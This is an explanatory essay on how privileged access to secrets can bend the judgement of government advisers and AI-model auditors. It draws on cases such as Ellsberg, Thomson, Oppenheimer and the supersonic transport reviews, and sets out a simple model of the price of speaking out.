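# Advisers with access to secrets: how privileged access can bend their judgement, and how to detect and limit it

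## What advisers with privileged access do, and what can go wrong

Governments and companies sometimes show a few outsiders information that they keep from everyone else, and ask for advice or an assessment in return. A defence ministry may brief a panel of physicists on a new weapon, or an AI company may let a testing group examine a model before release. These outsiders see restricted information, which its holder may lawfully keep from the public, such as classified documents, trade secrets or unpublished safety data. Privileged access is permission to see this information. The host, which may be a government department, an agency or a company, gives that permission to only a few people and can withdraw it.

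An adviser who wants to keep their access has a reason to be lenient towards whoever grants it. It is hard to establish whether advisers act on that reason, because the public record can look the same whether a change of mind was honest or influenced by the wish to keep access.

### What each side gets

Hosts want expertise they lack, and they want people to believe them. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* gives both kinds of reason for setting up committees in the United States. Committees can bring in new ideas from experts outside government, and they can take controversial topics out of politically charged arenas.

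David Anderson was Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a part-time post whose holder reads secret files and reports on how the terrorism laws work. In *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (2014), he wrote that a reviewer's approval is "worth having" because the reviewer understands both the threat and the measures against it. Criticism can be devastating for the same reason, and ministers find it harder to give the old reply, "If you had seen what I have seen".

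In 2012, for example, the British government wanted courts to hear some national security evidence in closed sessions that excluded the person suing the state and that person's own lawyers. Anderson could see the files behind the claim that some cases needed this, but Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights could not. The first briefings he received were too thin to support a view, and he told the committee so in public. The government then gave him unrestricted access to seven cases. He cautiously concluded that a small category of cases did need closed sessions, but he thought the government was asking for too much and that judges should decide when to use them.

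The government got a credible answer to its doubters, and Anderson gained knowledge and considerable influence and standing. In the debates that followed, 31 members of the two Houses referred to his evidence 87 times. About half of those references concerned opinions that did not rest on classified material. Access seems to add weight to whatever an adviser says, which gives advisers more reason to want it and to avoid losing it.

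Giving advisers access to its files also creates risks for the host. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that AI companies worry about exposing trade secrets and private data. Even someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers may be able to reverse-engineer some of its characteristics or extract training data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* raises the concern that evaluators who work inside one company might take what they learn to a rival.

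### Advising, auditing and overseeing

An adviser makes recommendations, and the host decides whether to follow them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which has governed most US federal advisory committees since 1972, makes their advice non-binding. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year. A federal official must approve each committee's meetings and agendas and attend every meeting.

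Auditors check the host's claims about itself for the benefit of people who rely on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as rigorous third-party verification of AI developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Current practice is looser. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the oversight as voluntary, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI had given each of its four assessors different terms. Some assessors are embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes such an arrangement for six staff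 from the nonprofit METR.

Overseers watch how the host uses its powers, on behalf of a parliament or the public. Anderson's post is an example, as is its nearest foreign equivalent, Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor.

Job titles are a poor guide to which of these roles a person really has. Three questions work better.

| | Advising: US federal advisory committee | Auditing: outside assessment of an AI company | Overseeing: UK terrorism-law reviewer |
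|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Usually the head of the agency that receives the advice | The company; Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases also approves individual team members | Ministers, since 2013 from a list that a panel draws up after open competition |
| Who may publish? | The public can inspect records and attend meetings, unless the agency head gives written reasons for closing a meeting | The contract settles it; Reuters saw one that bars confidential information without the company's consent | The reviewer reports to ministers, who must lay the report promptly before Parliament |
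| Who can end the access? | The agency, for committees it set up itself: the charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it | The company | Ministers, who alone decide on reappointment, up to a ten-year limit |

The host keeps some control in every column, even over the overseer. A strong legal position on one question also doesn't guarantee a strong position on the others. Australian law lets the monitor demand documents, and anyone who refuses faces up to six months in prison. But the prime minister didn't release the monitor's December 2012 report until May 2013, on the day of the federal budget, and the monitor later complained of "no apparent response" to any of its 21 recommendations. Anderson had no comparable statutory powers and relied mostly on convention, but he got the files he needed, and the government published his reports within three weeks.

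### Clearances, compartments and non-disclosure agreements

Governments control access through paperwork that matters a good deal to the balance of power between host and adviser. In the United States, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" before seeing a classified document, according to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* from ISOO, the office that supervises classification. A "need to know" means that the person's work requires that particular information.

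A security clearance means that a background investigation has found someone trustworthy enough to be eligible for access to classified information, but it doesn't by itself give them access to any of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, which correspond to the damage that disclosure would do. Agencies restrict the most sensitive material further. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes cover particular projects. Someone with a top secret clearance still can't see what is in a compartment unless they have been admitted to it. About 4.2 million people held a clearance of some kind in October 2019, so admission to a compartment is more likely to set an adviser apart than the clearance itself.

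A federal agency has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, and usually the same agency decides whether to grant it. People who lose a clearance can appeal, typically within the agency, and courts generally do not review the outcome. ISOO states that people who no longer require classified information should not keep their clearances, so an adviser can lose access without any misconduct, just because the agency has stopped asking for advice.

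The non-disclosure agreement binds signers during their period of access "and at all times thereafter", in the words of the U.S. Government's *Standard Form 312*. Signers may not alter its wording, and they may not confirm a secret even after a newspaper prints it. The standard form does not require them to submit their writing for review before publication, but agreements for compartmented information do, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

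Companies use contracts to similar effect. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers usually write a separate contract for each assessor, and that the public rarely sees the terms. In both settings, an adviser who has changed position may be unable to show anyone why.

### Four explanations of a softened adviser

Ruth Hale, an invented engineer, co-writes an article calling a military fuel depot an intolerable danger to the town beside it. The defence ministry then gives her security clearance and a seat on its safety panel. Three years later she signs a report that finds the risk acceptable. When a journalist asks what changed, she replies that she has seen material she cannot discuss.

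Perhaps the files contain fire tests in which the tanks stayed intact at temperatures far above those she had assumed. Any competent critic who read the results would change their mind. This is learning from access, a change of view justified by the restricted information, and it is much of the reason for letting her see the files.

Suppose instead that the tests are unremarkable and Hale still puts the chance of a serious fire at one in a thousand each year. But she has spent three years among officers who have lived with the depot for decades, and a risk that once appalled her now seems ordinary. This is value drift, a gradual change in what an adviser cares about or will tolerate. Hale may not notice it, and she would sincerely deny it.

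In another version, Hale still thinks the depot intolerable. But the ministry declined to reappoint the last member who wrote a critical report, and every year its staff draft the panel's conclusions and the members sign them. This is capture, in which a body meant to serve the public or another principal regularly serves its host instead. Capture is a pattern in the panel's output over time, so a single mild report cannot establish it. It can happen because members are frightened or because their views have drifted.

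It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. Her co-author wrote the fierce sentence in the article, and Hale had told a ministry official at a conference that she thought it overdone. The ministry invited her instead of the co-author. Selection, in which the host chooses advisers who already agree with it, looks like drift to anyone who knows only the article and the report.

Hale would give the journalist the same answer in all four versions, and the mechanisms can also occur together, but the remedies differ. Rotation, a rule that replaces advisers after a fixed time, might limit drift, but it would lose some of what Hale had learned and would not stop a ministry from picking each successor for agreeing with it.

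Anderson's own record contains a puzzle of this sort. British law then let police question travellers at ports for up to nine hours without suspecting them of anything. In 2013 he recommended changes, but his advice on how much suspicion police should need before using their more intrusive powers was less bold than that of the parliamentary human rights committee. He wrote that this was perhaps a consequence of the time he had spent observing operations at the port. Capture is an unlikely explanation, since he had twice called for a full public review of the same power. Selection is also unlikely, because when the Home Office offered him the post, he was representing an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden whose assets the government had insisted on freezing. His account does not distinguish between the two remaining explanations, learning and drift.

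### What the evidence has to show

The useful question is whether the same person, knowing the same facts, judges or speaks differently because the host could end the access. Holding the person fixed rules out selection, and holding the facts fixed rules out learning. The question also leaves out drift caused by long company with the host's staff, which could affect even an adviser with a permanent right of access. That drift would be worth correcting, but secure tenure would not correct it. The risk of losing access could distort Hale's judgement, leading Hale to believe that the depot is safe, or it could keep Hale quiet despite believing that the depot is unsafe.

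Advisers' agreement with the institution that gives them access does not show whether that access has bent their judgement. One commentator cited by Anderson contrasted an earlier reviewer, Viscount Colville, and his "nagging concern for civil liberties" with the uncritical approach of Colville's successor, John Rowe. But Rowe kept defending exclusion orders, which confined a person to one part of the United Kingdom, after an incoming minister had signalled that he was inclined to let them lapse. If Rowe had only wanted to please the government, he would have changed his position when it did.

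Some believe that access itself corrupts advisers. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned that people with secret knowledge stop listening to those without it. The former US official James Thomson described an "effectiveness trap", in which advisers stay silent now to remain influential later. But Anderson believes access makes the advice worth having, though he accepts that a reviewer can go "native" and that review can shield powers from scrutiny. He cites a judge who refused in 2011 to hear a challenge to the port powers, partly because the previous reviewer's annual reports had confirmed the need for them.

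In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) trace the problem to money and careers. Many assessors are small organisations that may come to rely on one AI company's contracts, hold its shares or later take its jobs. Each of these is a conflict of interest, meaning an interest that could sway an assessor's judgement, and each could arise without access to secrets. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books. Tom's Guide reports a similar argument in an open letter from a group of AI evaluators, who say embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

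If secrecy itself makes advisers less critical, it should affect even those with secure incomes and other careers. If the cause is dependence on the host, the host can keep its secrets and still get frank advice from an adviser who does not need the post. Anderson is closer to the second view than his praise of access suggests. He opposed making the reviewer's job full-time because he thought that practising an independent profession alongside it was the surest protection against the pressures of the role.

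## How access can change an adviser's judgement

Most of the classic accounts of how access changes advisers come from people who served the American or British government in the mid-twentieth century and described what they saw in their colleagues and themselves. Psychologists have tested parts of these accounts.

### Losing the ability to listen

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. He had been a government consultant for years and knew top secret material well. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did classified work for the Pentagon, told him that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances above top secret, and described how they would affect him. Ellsberg recounts the conversation in his memoir *Secrets* (2002).

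Ellsberg said that Kissinger would first feel exhilarated. Almost as fast, he would feel like a fool, because he had spent years criticising presidents' decisions without knowing this information existed, and because colleagues had hidden the fact that they had it so well. The embarrassment would last about two weeks. Once he was used to reading the daily intelligence, he would forget ever having lacked it and think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn how much the material left out, how often it was wrong, and that it could mislead him as badly as the *New York Times* could.

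By then Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the clearances. Whenever an outside expert spoke, he would have to ask himself whether that person would give the same advice if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg thought this so wearing that people give up and stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they begin to treat the outsider as someone to manipulate.

Kissinger's imagined question is fair, since an expert who has not seen the fire tests on a fuel depot may well be wrong about the depot. The mistake is to assume the answer every time without working it out. Contempt for outsiders also sets in within weeks, while the experience that might correct it takes years, so an adviser appointed for two years could leave before learning how unreliable the secret material is.

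If Ellsberg is right, an observer would see an adviser with access consult fewer people without it, and answer their arguments by pointing to what they cannot know. A permanent right of access would not prevent this, because the cause is the information and not the threat of losing access. Even without becoming fond of the host, the adviser is likely to move towards the views of the host's staff, because the people the adviser still listens to will mostly be those staff.

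Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself, so he was well placed to describe it. But his is a single account, published more than thirty years after the conversation, when he had long been a public opponent of government secrecy.

### Overrating the secret document

Ellsberg's account implies that newcomers trust secret material too much. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested a version of that idea on people with no special access. They expected people to use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging quality. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, summarises their reasons. Secret information is sometimes better, as a tip about a share price can be. People also know from experience that secrets tend to be interesting, and they see governments go to great trouble over them.

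According to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press article about the research, the first experiment used 97 Americans recruited online. Each played a State Department adviser recommending whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one good and one bad thing about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the bad information was classified and the good information public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from one to five, support averaged 2.53 when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was.

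In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of fighter jets by Belarus to Peru. According to a note from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the State Department supported US intervention in its paper and the National Security Council opposed it in the other. Every student read both papers, but only one was stamped as formerly secret. Richey reports that students rated the quality of papers with the stamp at 7.46 out of 11 on average and those without it at 6.93, a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

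That average may hide a difference between the two papers. According to the press article, the Council's paper scored 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. If the two groups of students were about equal in size, the overall figures imply that the State Department's paper scored roughly 6.9 with the stamp and 7.0 without it. The stamp would then have raised the score of the Council's paper by more than a point without helping the State Department's. Perhaps people expect better secrets from the National Security Council than from diplomats.

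The third experiment matters most for anyone whose job is to judge a host's decisions. Participants read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and learned that the National Security Council had used it to make decisions. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers as finding that people who believed the memo had been secret thought it more useful, important and accurate, and also thought the Council's actions wiser. Richey gives a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of information and their ratings of decisions. A reviewer who reacted the same way would judge a decision more favourably just because the evidence for it was secret.

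A comment under Richey's post, signed Dick Heuer, objects that a preference for secret information is a bias only if that information is less likely to be right. Nicholas Bohm, one of Schneier's readers, notes that governments say they keep minutes secret so that people will speak frankly. He argues that it is reasonable to believe them and to expect more candour in a paper that wasn't written for the public. Both objections are good. The experiments kept the text the same and changed only the label, so they show that the label affects people's ratings, but not how much it should. The label's influence is clearly a problem when an adviser could check the content but relies on the label instead, or when the host chooses which of its own arguments to label secret.

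This doesn't show how large the effect is in experienced advisers. The participants were students and online volunteers reading about unfamiliar arms deals, and they had little but the label to guide them. Ellsberg's timetable suggests that the effect should be strongest in the first two or three years and then fade. A new adviser may be showing the effect if they give a claim more weight after reading it in a classified file than they did when a newspaper printed it on the same evidence.

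### Being trusted as part of who one is

Ellsberg, in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, adds a social explanation. He had held a dozen clearances above top secret, and he writes that the promise to keep secrets becomes "virtually part of one's core identity". A prestigious group invites only people it has watched and tested to make that promise, so the invitation is an honour, and accepting it makes them members. Their self-respect then depends partly on deserving the group's trust, and keeping its secrets becomes a habit that extends to lying. When Ellsberg's friend and colleague Tony Russo asked whether he knew anyone with access to the study of the Vietnam War later known as the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg found it easy to lie and say no, although the study was in his office safe.

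Ellsberg writes that losing every clearance would amount to "social death" for officials who think of themselves as the president's men. He gave the Pentagon Papers to the press in 1971, and for at least fifteen years after his trial ended, all but two or three of his former colleagues refused to be in the same room with him. He was still making the argument at 91, in Kingsbury's (2023) interview *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*. He said that people who have spent a lifetime proving that they can keep secrets find that trust hard to give up, and that they lose track of their responsibilities as citizens.

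The British novelist C. P. Snow recruited scientists as a civil servant during the Second World War. In *Science and Government* (1961), a book about two rival scientific advisers of that period, he described a "euphoria of secrecy" that affected otherwise prudent men. Their judgement became reckless because they were hoarding a secret about the other side, and they forgot that someone very like them on the other side was hoarding a similar secret about theirs. Snow thought it unwise to take advice from people in that condition. The overconfidence he described can make an adviser wrong in the host's favour or against it, whereas the loyalty that concerned Ellsberg biases advice in only one direction.

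Ellsberg's evidence is mostly about leaks. The punishments he describes fell on people who gave away secrets, whereas an adviser who writes a harsh report through the proper channels reveals no secrets. Loyalty would soften that report only if the adviser felt that criticism was also a kind of betrayal. Ellsberg's examples suggest that this depends on who hears the criticism. Officials who opposed the Vietnam War inside the government could keep their jobs as long as they were quiet about it and did not take their case to Congress or the press.

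An adviser motivated by loyalty is likely to be franker in private memos than in public reports. This gap is likely to persist even after the adviser has left and has no access to protect. Ellsberg notes that officials who resigned over a policy often still declined to criticise their former bosses. Outsiders can enforce the same loyalty without meaning to. In 1974 James Thomson, a former White House official who went on to teach at Harvard, asked a hall of new students whether they admired what Ellsberg had done. Nearly all of them raised their hands, but few did when he asked whether they would hire him.

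### Staying quiet to stay useful

Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked why the able people around him had produced a disastrous war and where the doubters among them had been. Part of his answer was the effectiveness trap.

An official's most valuable possession, he wrote, is a reputation for effectiveness, which is a mixture of training, style and connections. The worst thing colleagues can whisper about an official is that his effectiveness is starting to decline. Officials therefore have to choose when to oppose the prevailing policy. In a meeting with the president or a cabinet secretary, the temptation to give way on this issue in order to be useful on the next is overwhelming. Staying in the job is also easy to justify, because resigning would give up any chance to do good, however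 small.

Thomson saw senior men with wealth, fame and a secure place in history keep quiet so as not to lose their connection with power. This is some evidence that a good income and another career don't make an adviser safe from the pressure, though such people may still give way less often than those who need the salary.

Some people did object, but Thomson thought the government made them harmless by welcoming their objections. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. This let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and his colleagues feel they had heard the other side, while the war kept growing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson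 admitted that he had enjoyed being his employer's "favorite dove".

Superiors also used the doubters to calm the war's critics, because the doubters understood those critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, a doubter who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark put after the title.

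The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's story in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. Hirschman argued that an official dissenter's complaints lose this weight for two reasons. Everyone knows in advance what the dissenter will say, so they can discount it. And by agreeing to object as a member of the team, the dissenter gives up the strongest form of pressure available, the threat to resign in protest.

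Hirschman also explained why such people may stay longest where they do least good. Members usually want to leave an organisation more as it gets worse. But someone who believes they are preventing a catastrophe will feel more needed as the catastrophe gets closer, and each year they stay makes leaving harder to justify.

The records of a body like this would contain plenty of dissent. The minutes would show the chair inviting objections and members listening politely. Counting dissenting memos would give too favourable a picture, because the signs of trouble would be that the decisions never changed and nobody resigned in public. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) cites Thomson's account as sobering, and proposes that a leader instead arrange a structured debate between advocates with enough standing and bargaining skill to be taken seriously.

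Thomson did not claim that the trap explained everything. He allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. He also blamed exhaustion, the purge of China experts in the 1950s, and senior officials' personal stake in decisions they had already made. His account was also about full-time officials, whereas an outside adviser usually has another job to go back to. But advisers, like his colleagues, have to weigh speaking out against keeping their influence.

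### The price of speaking

A simple model makes that calculation explicit. Suppose a year of access is worth an amount A to the adviser. Later years count for less than earlier ones, so the adviser multiplies the value by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. All the access from next year onwards is then worth dA + d²A + d³A and so on, which adds up to dA/(1 − d). If criticising the host ends the access with probability p, the average cost of speaking is

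p·d·A/(1 − d).

If A is 1, d is 0.9 and p is 0.3, future access is worth 9, and the expected loss from speaking is 0.3 times that, or 2.7. By this calculation, even an adviser who cares only about doing good, and wants access only for the good it makes possible, will stay silent whenever speaking would achieve less than 2.7, or nearly three years' worth of access.

The price depends heavily on how long the adviser expects to stay.

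| Adviser's position (A = 1, d = 0.9, p = 0.3) | Value of future access | Price of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended post | 9 | 2.7 |
| Open-ended post on a panel with a one-in-five chance of closing each year for other reasons | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Fixed term with two more years to run | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Last year of a fixed term | 0 | 0 |

An adviser who is likely to lose the post anyway has less reason to protect it. Advisers also have to guess p, the probability of being punished for criticism, and they have little to base the guess on when hardly anyone speaks out. A panel may therefore stay silent even if its host has never punished a critic. Ellsberg writes that officials in his day greatly overestimated their chance of going to prison for a leak, but they did not overestimate the danger to their careers.

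The reasoning that leads to silence is flawed because the formula treats A, the value of access, as fixed. If access is valuable only because it lets the adviser speak later, A depends on what the adviser will later say. For an adviser who never speaks, A is zero, so the adviser would lose nothing by speaking and the reason for keeping quiet disappears. "Not this time" can therefore be a good argument in any one year but not in every year.

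If one matter comes up each year and all are equally important, the adviser gains nothing by waiting to speak, because speaking next year would at best achieve the same thing later. With the numbers above, what the adviser loses by speaking is 73% of what speaking would achieve, however much that is, so the adviser should always speak.

Now suppose that the issues vary in importance. In nine years out of ten the issue is minor and objecting would achieve 1, and in the tenth it is major and objecting would achieve 20. After discounting, an adviser who objects every time can expect to achieve about 7.8 in total before the host ends the arrangement, while one who objects only on major issues can expect about 15.7. An adviser who never objects achieves nothing. Staying silent on minor issues can therefore be a much better policy than always objecting, provided the adviser does object on the major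 ones.

Real access also brings benefits that do not depend on speaking out. Some are public, since an adviser may improve a policy through quiet suggestions that the host welcomes. The model leaves out such suggestions because they put nothing at risk. Other benefits are private, such as fees, standing and interesting company. An adviser who values those has a reason never to speak out, and can explain the silence in the same words as an adviser who is waiting for the right moment.

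### How the price gets into the judgement

So far the adviser knows what the problem is and decides whether to mention it, but an adviser's judgement may also shift without the adviser noticing. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman described this process in their 2006 article on auditors, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Auditors are hired and paid by the companies whose books they check. Moore and his colleagues thought that pressure to favour the client builds up gradually, without the auditor noticing, and called this "moral seduction". They thought most auditors never weigh the client's fees against the risk of disgrace, although a common view was that auditors do this and usually decide to be honest.

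Value drift can begin when an auditor honestly hopes that a client's accounts are sound. Many accounting questions have no single right answer, so the auditor can interpret doubtful evidence in the client's favour and sincerely believe that interpretation. If the client does something slightly more doubtful the next year, the auditor would have to explain why last year's version was acceptable in order to object. After several such years, the auditor may approve something that would have been shocking at the start, without ever having decided to lower the standard.

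The same process would undermine the model, because the adviser has to estimate how much good speaking would do, and that estimate is open to bias. If speaking is justified when its benefit exceeds 2.7, and the true benefit is 4, the adviser should speak. But it would be more comfortable to estimate the benefit at only 2. The adviser then stays silent with a clear conscience, and gives anyone who asks the considered opinion that the problem is minor.

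Something like this may have happened in January 1965, when Thomson took one of the most senior figures in the administration aside at a dinner and said he was worried about plans to bomb North Vietnam. The official told him not to worry. He was convinced that before the plans took effect, a neutral government would come to power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave. Thomson called this wishful thinking. The belief was also convenient, because without it the official would have had to object to the plans.

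Moral seduction and the effectiveness trap should leave different traces. People in the trap know that they are holding back, and may say so to a friend or in a diary. Someone whose judgement has shifted through moral seduction will say the same thing in private as in public, so a secret ballot would not expose the shift. The shift should be largest where the evidence is ambiguous and smallest where a clear rule leaves little room for misreading. Penalties for lying should have little effect, because the adviser believes what they say.

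Critics can use a theory of unconscious bias to dismiss any adviser who disagrees with them. Neither their accusation nor the adviser's denial proves anything. A fair test needs other people who can see the same evidence and don't stand to lose access. If they reach the same conclusion, the adviser's view is better explained by what the adviser learned through access than by bias.

### Telling a chosen battle from the trap

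Ruth Hale, the invented engineer on the fuel depot's safety panel, might let a weak paragraph about evacuation routes go through because she is saving her influence for a fight over the two tanks nearest the school. She could be right, because if she contested every paragraph, the ministry might stop listening or replace her with someone who contested none. But she would give the same explanation, and believe it, if she were in the trap.

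Her actions before the dispute are better evidence than what she says during it. Suppose that in January she had written that she would refuse to sign any report that left those two tanks in place, and had given the note to someone outside the ministry. She would have set her threshold before refusing had consequences for her. If she signs such a report in June, she needs a reason. A good one would be something she has since read in the files, which she could show to another engineer with the same clearance, though not to a journalist. If she can say only that the timing was wrong, the note counts against her.

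Another check is whether the adviser's threshold for objecting rises over time. An adviser who is choosing battles will let minor matters pass and oppose the more serious ones. An adviser in the trap judges each new matter slightly too small to oppose, including some they would once have called intolerable. A single year without objections is not enough to tell the two apart, especially if nothing serious came up.

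The end of a fixed term is especially revealing because, in the model, Hale then loses nothing by speaking, and any influence she has not used will soon be worthless. If she was saving it for something, her last reports should be her bluntest. Continued silence would need another explanation. She may be hoping for a further appointment, may not want to hurt people she has come to like, or may have come to believe that the depot is safe.

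## What the history of secret government advisers shows

Four questions make cases of secret advice easier to compare: what the advisers saw, what they advised, whether they spoke to outsiders, and what happened to their access. The answers rarely show what an adviser privately believed. But in a few cases, the same people judged much the same facts twice, once before their host committed itself and once after.

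### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American officials and physicists wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. The committee's members were scientists and engineers from outside the agency who had access to the secret weapons work. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

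Over two days in October, the committee heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's own intelligence staff. None of the eight members present endorsed the programme in the report they then sent to the commission (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six, including Oppenheimer and Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, opposed ever producing the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too.

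The members did not present a moral objection as a technical one. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, although a lower estimate would have helped their case. They were not hostile to the commission's wider aims either, since they also urged it to increase work on battlefield atomic weapons.

The advisers kept their opposition inside the government, but asked the commission to declassify enough information for a public statement. When they met again five weeks later, none wanted to change position. President Truman overruled them in January 1950.

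Rabi went on to chair the committee, and DuBridge later became a president's science adviser. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after a hearing that covered his past Communist associations as well as his advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces part of the cross-examination, in which Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. The commission's lawyer then read out the sentence against ever producing the bomb, and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme.

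*Toward an Open Advisory System* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) notes that officials had already investigated most of the charges against J. Robert Oppenheimer twice and dismissed them as relatively unimportant. Many scientists believed that his opponents in the military wanted to destroy his influence. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision to revoke his security clearance.

The 1949 advice is good evidence that the advisers were independent. The hearing is evidence that private advice can endanger the adviser, because Oppenheimer had to answer for a confidential paper that was nearly five years old. But he was the only one of the eight to lose his clearance in this way, and because he also faced other charges, we can't tell how much the paper contributed.

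### Two answers about the supersonic transport

President Eisenhower brought a group of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members worked part-time and saw military secrets, and its chairman was usually also the president's full-time science adviser.

In 1969 President Nixon had to decide whether to keep paying for a supersonic airliner, which the government had been developing since 1963. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes the two reviews he commissioned and his response. A committee of senior officials, including DuBridge, by then Nixon's science adviser, received very unfavourable reports from its working panels. A separate panel of outside experts under Richard Garwin, a physicist and member of the president's committee, recommended ending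 government funding for the aircraft. Nixon went ahead anyway, and his staff kept Garwin's report secret.

In April 1970 Senator William Proxmire, an opponent of the project, wrote to the officials who had served on the first committee to ask whether they had learned anything in the past year that changed their views. Everyone who replied, except DuBridge, said their views had not changed substantially.

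In March 1969 DuBridge wrote that the government should not subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". He later told Proxmire that the president had taken a broader view, and that he had come to share the president's faith that American industry could solve the remaining problems. When a congressman pressed him, he replied, "I am a soldier."

DuBridge mentioned no new finding about noise or cost, so anything he learned through his access is a weak explanation for his support. He may have talked himself into the president's view, or kept his old opinion and thought it his duty to support the decision. Although he was loyal, Nixon had a new science adviser by September.

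DuBridge had signed the most forceful version of the hydrogen bomb advice in 1949, when he ran a university and advised the government part-time. That contrast fits Anderson's belief that a separate profession protects a reviewer. But it is weak evidence, because DuBridge's colleagues on the 1969 committee were also government officials and most of them held to their views. They did not speak up, however, and opponents of the aircraft inside the administration generally stayed silent until someone in Congress asked them a direct question. Their silence looks more like Thomson's effectiveness trap than a change in judgement.

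Garwin did speak publicly, after DuBridge mentioned the secret report in public and congressional committees invited Garwin, its chairman, to testify. He criticised the aircraft using only published sources. His most quoted remark was that it would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off at once. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) quote his defence. He was not a full-time member of the administration and felt "like a lawyer who has many clients", who may work for a second client as long as he does not use the first one's information.

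### The end of the president's committee

Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971. By then, several former science advisers and committee members had also testified against Nixon's plan for an antiballistic missile system, meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. In the autumn of 1972, the President's Science Advisory Committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with Nixon and learned that he was abolishing it. Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation, recalls in *In War and Peace* (2002) that he arrived late and heard the physicist Luis Alvarez blurt out "We've been fired" as the members were leaving.

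Peace Magazine's obituary, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, attributes the committee's abolition in significant part to Garwin's public stands. Stever agrees that public dissent was an immediate reason but thinks that explanation alone is too simple. In the 1950s the scientists had been almost the only source of national security advice inside the White House. Kennedy then built up the National Security Council staff, which took over that work, while the scientists moved on to subjects such as food and the environment, where they could offer fewer clear answers. The National Academies' *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising* also points to strained relations with universities over the Vietnam War and to weaknesses the committee had throughout its existence.

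If Stever is right, public criticism helped end a committee that had already lost much of its usefulness to the president. A host may tolerate criticism from advisers it needs but dismiss less useful ones for it.

Garwin went on advising the government for decades. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001), he was chairing a State Department arms control board when the incoming George W. Bush administration dismissed the whole board. In 1973, members of the president's committee who had said nothing in public lost their places along with those who had testified. When a host punishes a whole committee, each member has a reason to discourage the others from speaking, even members who agree with the criticism.

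### JASON and the bombing of North Vietnam

JASON is a group of academic scientists, formed around 1960, who spend part of each summer on classified problems for the US government. In the summer of 1966 its members studied the bombing of North Vietnam. According to *The Advisor's Dilemma* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), they argued in a secret report that the bombing was not working. Some prominent scientists may have had wider misgivings about the war, but the report contained no moral objection.

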